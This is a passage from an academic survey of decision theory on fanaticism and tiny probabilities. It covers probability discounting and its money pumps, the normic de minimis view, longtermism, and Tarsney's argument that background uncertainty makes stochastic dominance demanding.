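Tail discounting does not rule out every long shot. Suppose someone thinks she has a 1% chance of an afterlife as good as anything Pascal's mugger promises. The probability of outcomes that good is then too large to fit entirely within the tail she ignores, so even a tiny increase in it counts. Versions that consider only the difference an option makes, as Barrett suggests, avoid this problem but violate stochastic dominance.

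### Small risks that add up

In a 2016 reply to Smith, Yoaav Isaacs objected that people who ignore small probabilities will run enormous risks for trivial rewards if they face the risks one at a time. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and each press of a button pays one cent and carries a one-in-2-million chance of death. The agent ignores the risk of each press because it is below the threshold, and so keeps pressing. Pressing 2 million times would pay $20,000 in total and carry a 63% chance of death.

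Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. She would compare whole policies and notice that pressing the button 2 million times is very dangerous. Pruss likewise suggests trimming the outcomes of policies rather than of single choices, so that small chances count if they come up often enough. This answers the example, but it requires some account of which choices belong together. It also weakens the protection against muggers, since a long enough series of tiny chances adds up to a chance the agent cannot ignore.

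Kosonen's main objection doesn't require such a series. Suppose the threshold is one in 1,000 and a fair coin is about to be tossed. If it lands tails, the agent gets nothing. If it lands heads, she chooses between $10 and a ticket with a 0.0015 chance of winning $1 billion. After heads, she will choose the ticket, because cutting off the best 0.001 of probability still leaves a 0.0005 chance of the prize, worth about $500,000. Before the toss, however, the plan of choosing the ticket gives her only a 0.00075 chance of the prize, which she ignores. She therefore prefers the plan of taking the $10, because that plan is worth $5 and the ticket plan is worth nothing to her.

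She can foresee that she will change her mind, so she is willing to pay $1 before the toss to have the ticket withdrawn. If she pays, she ends up with $9 after heads and loses $1 after tails. She could have kept her dollar and refused the ticket, which would have left her with $10 after heads and no loss after tails. She also knows the whole set-up in advance. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that this kind of loss is a sign of irrationality only if the agent has such knowledge, since anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent.

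The reversal violates Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, if X is better than Y, then a given chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, provided the prospects are otherwise identical. The agent prefers the ticket to $10, but prefers a half chance of $10 to a half chance of the ticket. Fanatics have a related problem. Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that anyone with the preferences behind the St Petersburg paradox violates a version of Independence for infinitely many possibilities. But people who discount small probabilities violate the axiom even with only a few possible outcomes.

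Kosonen considers several ways to avoid paying. The agent could be myopic, choosing whatever looks best now without considering what she will do later. She would then keep her dollar here, but she could lose it in a reversed set-up. Suppose she will automatically receive the ticket if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, she pays $1 to receive $10 after heads instead. If the coin lands heads, she trades the $10 for the ticket, so she has paid $1 for a ticket she would have received anyway.

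She could also be resolute, making a plan and keeping to it even when she later prefers something else. That works in the coin example, where she only has to turn down a ticket. Kosonen replies with an example involving losses, in which the threshold is 1%. The agent has a 98% chance of receiving $1. Otherwise, she must choose between getting nothing and tossing a coin to win $1 or lose $1 million. Planning to toss the coin gives her a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Because she ignores the loss, this plan seems to her to guarantee $1, which is better than a 98% chance of $1. If she is resolute, she will carry it out and risk $1 million on a coin toss to win $1. Even if she is not resolute, she would commit herself to the toss in advance if she could.

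Another policy is to avoid any step that leads to a plan she would reject if she could commit to one. This gives no guidance in the original example, because both paying the dollar and keeping it lead her to such a plan. She could adopt a weaker rule against paying more for a plan that she could have for less. That stops her from paying, but Kosonen finds it arbitrary to forbid this and not other plans that she considers bad. The rule also no longer applies if the probabilities change slightly, because the two plans then don't match exactly.

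Kosonen concludes that no plausible policy solves the problem. A defender of ignoring very small probabilities can reply that the problem depends on unrealistically high thresholds. With Monton's threshold, the agent would face the choice about losing $1 million only about once in a quadrillion times. This makes the problem unlikely to cost anyone money, but it does not make the agent's decision reasonable when the situation arises.

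### The choice of threshold

Proposed thresholds differ enormously. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old man's. He thought nobody would worry about this difference. Monton's threshold is more than ten billion times lower.

A low threshold still permits many fanatical choices. In the version of Pascal's mugging described earlier, the victim thinks the promise has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. That probability is above Monton's threshold, so a victim who applies the threshold and has unbounded utility still hands over his wallet. Beckstead and Thomas point out that no threshold rules out all and only the objectionable choices, because a gamble just above it seems as bad as one just below. A high threshold would rule out more of these gambles,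 but would also lead people to ignore ordinary dangers.

A sharp threshold also makes very small changes in probability matter a great deal. Someone with a chance of a great good just below the threshold will pay a substantial sum to raise it just above, however slight the increase. This is odd for a view meant to give tiny probabilities little weight. Monton discusses reducing probabilities slightly above the threshold without treating them as zero, which would make the jump smaller, but Kosonen notes that a large enough prize can make up for the reduction. If the threshold were vague, as in Barrett's reply to the spectrum argument, the agent would still have to draw the line somewhere.

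Monton accepts that the threshold is partly subjective. Kosonen finds this reasonable for personal preferences but less so for ethics, where the question is which prospect is actually better.

### Ignoring what one knows will not happen, or what would be abnormal

Some philosophers avoid a numerical threshold. Frank Hong argues that an agent should first set aside whatever she knows will not happen, and then maximize expected utility. If she knows the mugger is lying, she can ignore his promise. But to rule out long shots in general, she must also be able to know that a lottery ticket will lose, and many philosophers deny that anyone can know this from the odds alone.

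Kosonen argues that this view also leads to a money pump. Suppose one ticket wins a great prize if all seven of its numbers come up, and another wins a modest prize if at least five do. The agent holds the second ticket. She knows that the first will lose, but not that the second will. If five numbers come up, someone will offer to exchange her ticket for the first. She will then no longer know that the first ticket will lose, so she will accept. Foreseeing this, she pays now to prevent the offer, although she could have refused it for free. She might escape the money pump if knowing something always meant knowing that one knows it, because then she could not know that the first ticket will lose while being unsure whether she will keep that knowledge.

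In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Martin Smith argues that agents may ignore states of the world that would be highly abnormal given their evidence. A state is abnormal to the extent that it would need more explanation if it occurred than if it did not. Like Nicholas Smith, he permits agents to ignore such states but does not require it.

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raise three objections. The first is that the view permits dominated choices. Suppose one action has a utility of 1 in every state, while another has 1 in every normal state and −1 in an abnormal one. An agent who ignores the abnormal state may choose either. Martin Smith replies that she can break ties by ordinary expected utility. Tie-breaking works better here than it does for discounting outcomes, because she ignores the same states for every action, so a dominated action can never rank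 above the one that dominates it before the tie-break.

Their second objection is that the view lets people ignore risks they could easily manage, such as treatable diseases with no early symptoms. Martin Smith answers that abnormality depends on evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may reasonably ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when booking a trip. If she knew of a bite, the disease would need less explanation, and she might have to consider it.

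The third objection concerns severe risks, such as high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Martin Smith replies that knowing that levels are usually low does not make a high level abnormal, but a clear test result might. He accepts that his view sometimes lets people ignore possible disasters, and thinks this is correct. Otherwise, a shopper might have to choose between supermarkets based on which route is less likely to lead to a crash with a diplomat's car that starts a nuclear war.

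His answer about radon limits how much fanaticism the view can prevent. If rarity alone does not make something abnormal, winning a fair lottery is not abnormal either, however many tickets there are. The agent may ignore a mugger's story about magic, but must still consider a one-in-10^26 chance of a vast prize in a lottery she knows to be fair.

### Population ethics and the far future

Probability discounting also affects the ethical debate over the Repugnant Conclusion. This is Derek Parfit's name for the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Jacob Nebel argues for it from claims about what is good for one person, including that a mediocre life for certain is better for someone than a small enough chance of an excellent life.

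Suppose there are two prospects for a vast number of possible people. Under the first, they all get mediocre lives. Under the second, a lottery selects ten billion of them for excellent lives, and the rest never exist. If the first prospect is better for each person, then by Ex Ante Pareto it is better overall, even though the second is certain to produce ten billion excellent lives.

Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, replies that the last step fails if we discount small probabilities. Each person's chance of an excellent life may be small enough to ignore, but ten billion people are certain to have one. So what is better for each person need not be better overall. This blocks Nebel's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, but not others, such as the argument from total utilitarianism.

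People who discount small probabilities have to reject Ex Ante Pareto. Kosonen gives the example of someone who fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore. Firing therefore seems better for each of them, even though the bullet will probably hit somebody.

Longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions, the possible effects of our actions on the far future matter most. It may seem to depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits, such as the chance that one person's work prevents human extinction. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) argues that discounting tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

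One argument against longtermism is that extinction and similar catastrophes are too unlikely to consider. Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate that the total risk of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, is one in six over the next century. That is far above any reasonable threshold for ignoring a risk. Even if extinction were very unlikely, tail discounting would probably not exclude it, because worse outcomes are possible and extinction may not be among the worst outcomes that tail discounting ignores. Another argument is that we should expect far fewer future people once we ignore improbable scenarios such as settling space. Kosonen replies that conservative estimates still leave enough future people to support longtermism.

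In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that the strongest argument concerns the chance that any one person will make a difference. Someone who ignores improbable states can set aside the state in which her own action prevents a catastrophe. But suppose an asteroid is approaching, and many defense systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance to avoid a small cost, the asteroid will almost certainly hit, although together they could almost certainly have stopped it.

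Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities must either accept this result, which makes their view less plausible, or consider what a group can achieve together. If they consider the group, efforts to protect the far future also count, because many people working together may have a substantial chance of success. The second option gives up separability, because whether an operator should act would then depend on other people's defense systems.

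## Requiring only that one avoid dominated options

A person can also refuse long shots without putting a ceiling on utility or ignoring any probability. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes that an option is permissible if and only if no available alternative stochastically dominates it. The controversial part is the claim that rationality requires nothing more than avoiding dominated options.

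The rule is very lax when applied to a choice in isolation. Suppose one option has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and another has a 51% chance of saving 10. The expected values are 500 lives and 5.1 lives. But the second option is more likely to save at least 10 people, so the first does not dominate it, and the rule permits either. It even permits taking a 1% chance of saving 1,001 people over saving 1,000 for sure.

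Tarsney argues that real choices are different because of background uncertainty. Someone who cares about the total value in the world does not know how much value it contains apart from the effects of her choice. When she takes this into account, many more of her options turn out to be dominated.

### How background uncertainty creates dominance

Suppose someone can either do nothing or take a gamble with even odds of saving two lives or losing one. In isolation, neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a loss.

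Now add a background, the unknown value of everything the choice cannot affect, measured in lives. For any total *x*, the gamble changes the chance of reaching *x* in two ways:

- It raises the chance if the background falls short of *x* by two lives or fewer, because a success then makes up the shortfall.
- It lowers the chance if the background reaches *x* with less than one life to spare, because a failure then brings the total below *x*.

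Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching *x* if the background is more likely to lie in the two-life interval below *x* than in the one-life interval above it. The lower interval is twice as wide, so it is more probable as long as the background's density (its probability per unit of value) never changes by more than a factor of two within three lives. If that is true everywhere, the gamble raises the chance of reaching every total and so dominates doing nothing.

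Some backgrounds do not have this effect. If the background were certain to lie between 0 and 1,000 lives, only the gamble could bring the total below zero, so the gamble would not dominate. A bell curve does not have this effect either, because its density falls faster and faster away from the middle. Far enough into the left tail, the one-life interval is much more probable than the two-life interval below it.

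Tarsney therefore assumes that the background has large tails, meaning that |β′(*x*)|/β(*x*) never exceeds some finite number, where β(*x*) is the background's density and β′(*x*) is the slope of that density. This limits the percentage by which the density can change from one life to the next. The Laplace distribution, two exponential curves placed back to back, only just has large tails. Its density is *e*^(−|*x* − *μ*|/*ρ*)/(2*ρ*), where *μ* is the center and *ρ* sets the spread, and it falls by the same percentage per life however far out one goes. The background must also be probabilistically independent of which option the agent chooses and how it turns out.

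### The two theorems

To compare any two options A and B, let Δ(*x*) be the chance that A yields at least *x* minus the chance that B does, leaving out the background. Let Δ⁺ equal Δ where it is positive and zero elsewhere, and let Δ⁻ be the size of Δ where it is negative and zero elsewhere. The area under Δ⁺ minus the area under Δ⁻ is A's lead in expected value. By Tarsney's sufficiency theorem, A dominates B if

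∫Δ⁺(*x*) d*x* / ∫Δ⁻(*x*) d*x* > max β(*x* + *y*)/β(*x*),

where *y* ranges over distances smaller than the gap between the best and worst possible results of the two options. In the example, the areas are 1 and 0.5 and the gap is three lives, which gives the factor of two found above.

Stretching a large-tailed background distribution makes its density change more slowly, so the right-hand side approaches 1. The left-hand side is greater than 1 whenever A has the higher expected value. So if there are finitely many possible outcomes, the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominates when there is enough background uncertainty.

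The economists Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz independently discovered that background uncertainty can create dominance. As Tarsney reports, their 2020 paper also shows that independent background uncertainty never removes existing dominance and never makes an option dominate one with a higher expected value.

The necessity theorem explains why long shots are different. A dominates B only if

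max Δ(*x*) > max ∫Δ⁻(*x* − *y*) β(*y*) d*y*.

The left-hand side is the most that A adds to the chance of reaching any level, ignoring the background. The right-hand side is the most that A's disadvantages reduce the chance of reaching any total, with the background included. A prize with probability *p* cannot raise the chance of reaching any total by more than *p*, however large the prize is. So for any given background, there is a probability below which no prize can offset a long shot's disadvantages and make it compulsory.

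### How strict the rule becomes

Tarsney illustrates this with a Laplace background that has 95% of its probability within 500 lives either side of zero, which makes *ρ* about 166.9. The gamble has a 0.5 chance of costing one life and a chance *p* of saving *a* lives, and otherwise does nothing. It dominates doing nothing when *p* is greater than

0.5 × (*e*^(1/*ρ*) − 1)/(1 − *e*^(−*a*/*ρ*)).

Tarsney gives the results for prizes of 2 and 2,000 lives, and the formula supplies the others.

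| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance above which expected value requires it | Chance above which dominance requires it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.0266 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |
| 2 million | 0.00000025 | 0.0030 |

The two rules nearly agree for small prizes, even though this background is far narrower than anyone's real uncertainty about the world, but they diverge for large ones. Once the prize is much larger than the spread of the background, increasing it further has almost no effect on the required chance, which stays at about 0.0030. A heavier-tailed background with the same 95% range gives similar required chances, about 0.26 for 2 lives and 0.0095 for 2,000.

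We can derive a rough threshold for a choice between saving *s* lives for sure and a tiny chance of saving vastly more. The safe bet raises the chance of reaching a total *x* by the probability that the background falls short of *x* by *s* lives or fewer. Half of the background's probability lies between its 25th and 75th percentiles, a distance called the interquartile range. An interval of *s* lives there therefore has an average probability of 0.5 × *s* divided by that range, and somewhat more near the peak. A long shot with a smaller probability than this cannot dominate. Tarsney rounds the threshold to *s* divided by the interquartile range, which is accurate to within a factor of about two for common distributions. If the safe bet saves 10 lives and the range is 10^9 lives, the threshold is about 10^-8.

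In the version of Pascal's mugging described earlier, the wallet is worth ten happy days and the promise has one chance in a quadrillion of being true. If a life is about 25,000 days and the interquartile range is 10^9 lives, the threshold is about 4 × 10^-13. The promise is much less likely than that, so the victim may keep his wallet whatever the mugger offers. But this depends on how uncertain he is about the rest of the world. If the interquartile range is above several hundred billion lives, the threshold falls below one in a quadrillion, and he must hand over the wallet if the mugger promises enough.

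The same calculation applies to human extinction. Suppose someone can either save 100 lives for sure or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and survival could lead to 10^52 future lives, as Nick Bostrom estimates. Reducing the risk probably dominates if the interquartile range is well above 10^11 lives. If she can reduce the risk by only 10^-30, the expected gain is still 10^22 lives, but she would not have to choose it over saving the 100 unless the range were around 10^32 lives.

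### How uncertain we are about the world

Tarsney gives three reasons to think that our uncertainty about total value has large tails. With thinner tails, a person would have to be enormously more confident in one extreme hypothesis than in the next, for example that the universe contains −18,946,867,974,834 units of value rather than −18,946,867,974,835, and nobody has evidence that could justify such a difference in confidence.

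His second reason comes from cosmology, where there is no known upper limit on the size of the universe. One prior that cosmologists use for finite universes makes the density of a volume *V* proportional to *V*^(−5/3). On this prior, the universe is only about 4.6 times less likely to exceed 10*V* than to exceed *V*. We cannot distinguish very large universes by observation, so our observations leave the tail of this prior almost unchanged. Because average welfare could be positive or negative, a heavy tail for size produces heavy tails for value in both directions.

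The third reason is that uncertainty about which distribution to use also produces large tails. When someone averages several distributions, the one with the heaviest tails determines how the average behaves far from the middle, so even a little confidence in a heavy-tailed distribution is usually enough to give the average large tails.

The uncertainty is also wide. About 10^11 humans have lived, along with perhaps more than 10^21 other vertebrates, and we do not know whether their lives were good on average. We know even less about life elsewhere. Tarsney concludes that the interquartile range is at least around 10^9 lives and may be much larger.

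Independence is harder to satisfy. Uncertainty about which animals are conscious, for instance, affects both the value of past animal lives and the value of a charity that helps animals now. The theorems apply only to the uncertainty that remains after one sets such links aside.

### Duties that depend on distant facts

On this view, whether someone must take a risk to save lives can depend on how uncertain she is about the welfare of beings in other galaxies. This violates separability, as Tarsney recognizes. He tries to make this seem less strange with the case of Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, who must choose between 100 happy years for sure and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable.

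Now suppose a magic box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of years, drawn from a Laplace distribution centered on zero with *ρ* equal to 10,000. Methuselah's chance of ending up with at least 100 years is 50% if he takes the 100 years and about 50.2% if he gambles. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching every other total, so it now seems clear that he should gamble. Tarsney argues that a utilitarian who is uncertain about distant welfare is in the same position, because it makes no difference to her whose welfare is at stake.

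The case is less convincing if Methuselah can open the box before he chooses. Whatever number he finds, he then faces the original choice again, and the rule lets him take the 100 years. The gamble is therefore compulsory only while he does not know the number. This violates reflection, which fanatics also violate in the St Petersburg money pump.

The result may not apply to an agent who cares only about the difference her own choice makes, as Barrett suggests moderates might. She ignores background value, so saving 100 lives remains a sure gain of 100, and she is always permitted to refuse the long shot. The drawback, as before, is that she will sometimes choose a dominated option.

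Someone who cares only about their family or village still faces background uncertainty about how well those people will fare. Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is usually large compared with what is at stake in an ordinary choice. But it is much narrower than uncertainty about the universe as a whole, so such a person is freer to refuse long shots.

### Too strict or too weak

Kosonen notes that the rule can still require choices that look fanatical. With an interquartile range of 10^9 lives, someone may have to give up saving one person for a roughly one in 500 million chance of saving a vast number. Tarsney does not regard this as an objection because he thinks the case against choosing dominated options is much stronger than any intuition about tiny probabilities. He concludes that we have good reason to take gambles that had seemed absurd. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the view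 less attractive to anyone who adopted it to avoid long shots that seem absurd.

Others find the rule too weak. Nuño Sempere's *Infinite Ethics 101* (2022) calls it "absurd" as a complete replacement for expected value, and suggests using dominance as a backup when expected values fail. One might agree because, if Methuselah had no box and the gamble offered him a 99% chance of 1,500 years, the rule would still let him choose the 100 years.

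Tarsney allows that someone can keep expected utility theory and add his results to it, since that theory already forbids dominated options. The theorems still limit how cautious or reckless her utility function can make her in practice. But he prefers the stronger view that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options, partly because it can rank some options that expected value cannot. For example, it ranks the improved St Petersburg game above the standard one, although both have infinite expected value.

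An infinite universe is a more serious difficulty, because saving a life may not change an infinite total. Tarsney admits that extending his theorems to this case requires a theory of infinite value that nobody has yet developed. He replies that expected value handles such cases even worse. Suppose the world has a 45% chance of being infinitely good, a 45% chance of being infinitely bad, and a 10% chance of having a finite value, which is 10 under one option and 11 under the other. Both expected values are undefined, but the second option stochastically dominates the first. If an agent cannot change the chances of the infinite outcomes, she can ignore them and compare the finite ones.

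The usual definition of dominance can give wrong results when numbers cannot represent the values at stake. Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* gives the example of Inga, who wants a café with good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere. She cannot say that either is better than the other, or that they are equally good.

| | Both | Coffee only | Atmosphere only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percolator | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
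| Quixote's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Each café has a 2/3 chance of an outcome at least as good as coffee alone, and the same chance of one at least as good as atmosphere alone. The Percolator is more likely to offer both, so it dominates Quixote's by the usual definition. But it has a 1/3 chance of being closed, and if that would ruin Inga's day, Quixote's is plainly better.

Russell's remedy is to compare the options' chances of yielding an outcome in a given set. He uses every set that, if it includes an outcome, also includes all outcomes at least as good. One such set contains every outcome except "neither". Quixote's is certain to yield an outcome in this set and the Percolator is not, so the Percolator no longer dominates. The two definitions agree when real numbers represent the outcomes, so Tarsney's theorems still hold. But Tarsney also recommends dominance for incomparable and infinite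 values, where he needs the corrected definition.

### Permissivism

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends a permissivist view on which rational people may be fairly fanatical, fairly anti-fanatical or undecided. He interprets a preference for A over B as an intention not to choose B when A is available. An agent may have no such intention about some pairs of options. But she must not adopt a plan if another available plan leads to a prospect that dominates the first plan's prospect.

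This requirement rules out full fanaticism. In the money pump described earlier, the fanatic's plan to exchange every result of the improved St Petersburg game amounts to choosing the standard game, which the improved one dominates. To satisfy the requirement, she must plan to keep at least some results. Similarly, Methuselah must plan not to take the 100 years for at least some of the numbers he might find in the box.

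The requirement also answers an objection to incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between a long shot and a safe bet, or between the long shot and a slightly improved safe bet. She might exchange the improved safe bet for the long shot, then the long shot for the ordinary safe bet, and end up worse off than she started. Tarsney replies that if she gives up the improved safe bet, she must intend not to accept the ordinary one later. This protects her as long as she keeps to that intention.

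Permissivism accommodates fanatics better than it does their opponents. It permits an agent to rank any finite set of options exactly by expected value, but she cannot always follow General Anti-Fanaticism, because it can require circular preferences among finitely many options.

Tarsney thinks the choice of theory often matters less in practice than it seems. If value is impartial and adds up across lives, background uncertainty makes many options with higher expected value dominant. Any theory that forbids dominated options, including bounded utility and standard forms of tail discounting, must then recommend the dominant ones. An agent with bounded utility may be very cautious about enormous differences in total value, but her utility is nearly linear over the small range that one choice normally affects.

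Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, enough to save about one life through public health programs in poor countries. She could instead spend it on trying to prevent human extinction. On his more cautious assumptions, this would raise the chance of a vast and valuable future by about 1.4 × 10^-15, and on his more optimistic ones by about 3.5 × 10^-12. By the rough threshold, trying to prevent extinction dominates if the interquartile range is above about 7 × 10^14 lives in the first case, or 3 × 10^11 in the second. He thinks our uncertainty is very likely wide enough, especially if animal welfare counts.

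Stochastic dominance and expected value maximization stop agreeing when the probabilities become even smaller. There is a tiny chance that any given person is carrying a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity, so maximizing expected value might require everyone to wear full protective equipment to work every day. But this would reduce the risk of extinction so little, relative to the burden it imposes, that stochastic dominance probably does not require it, however many future lives are at stake.
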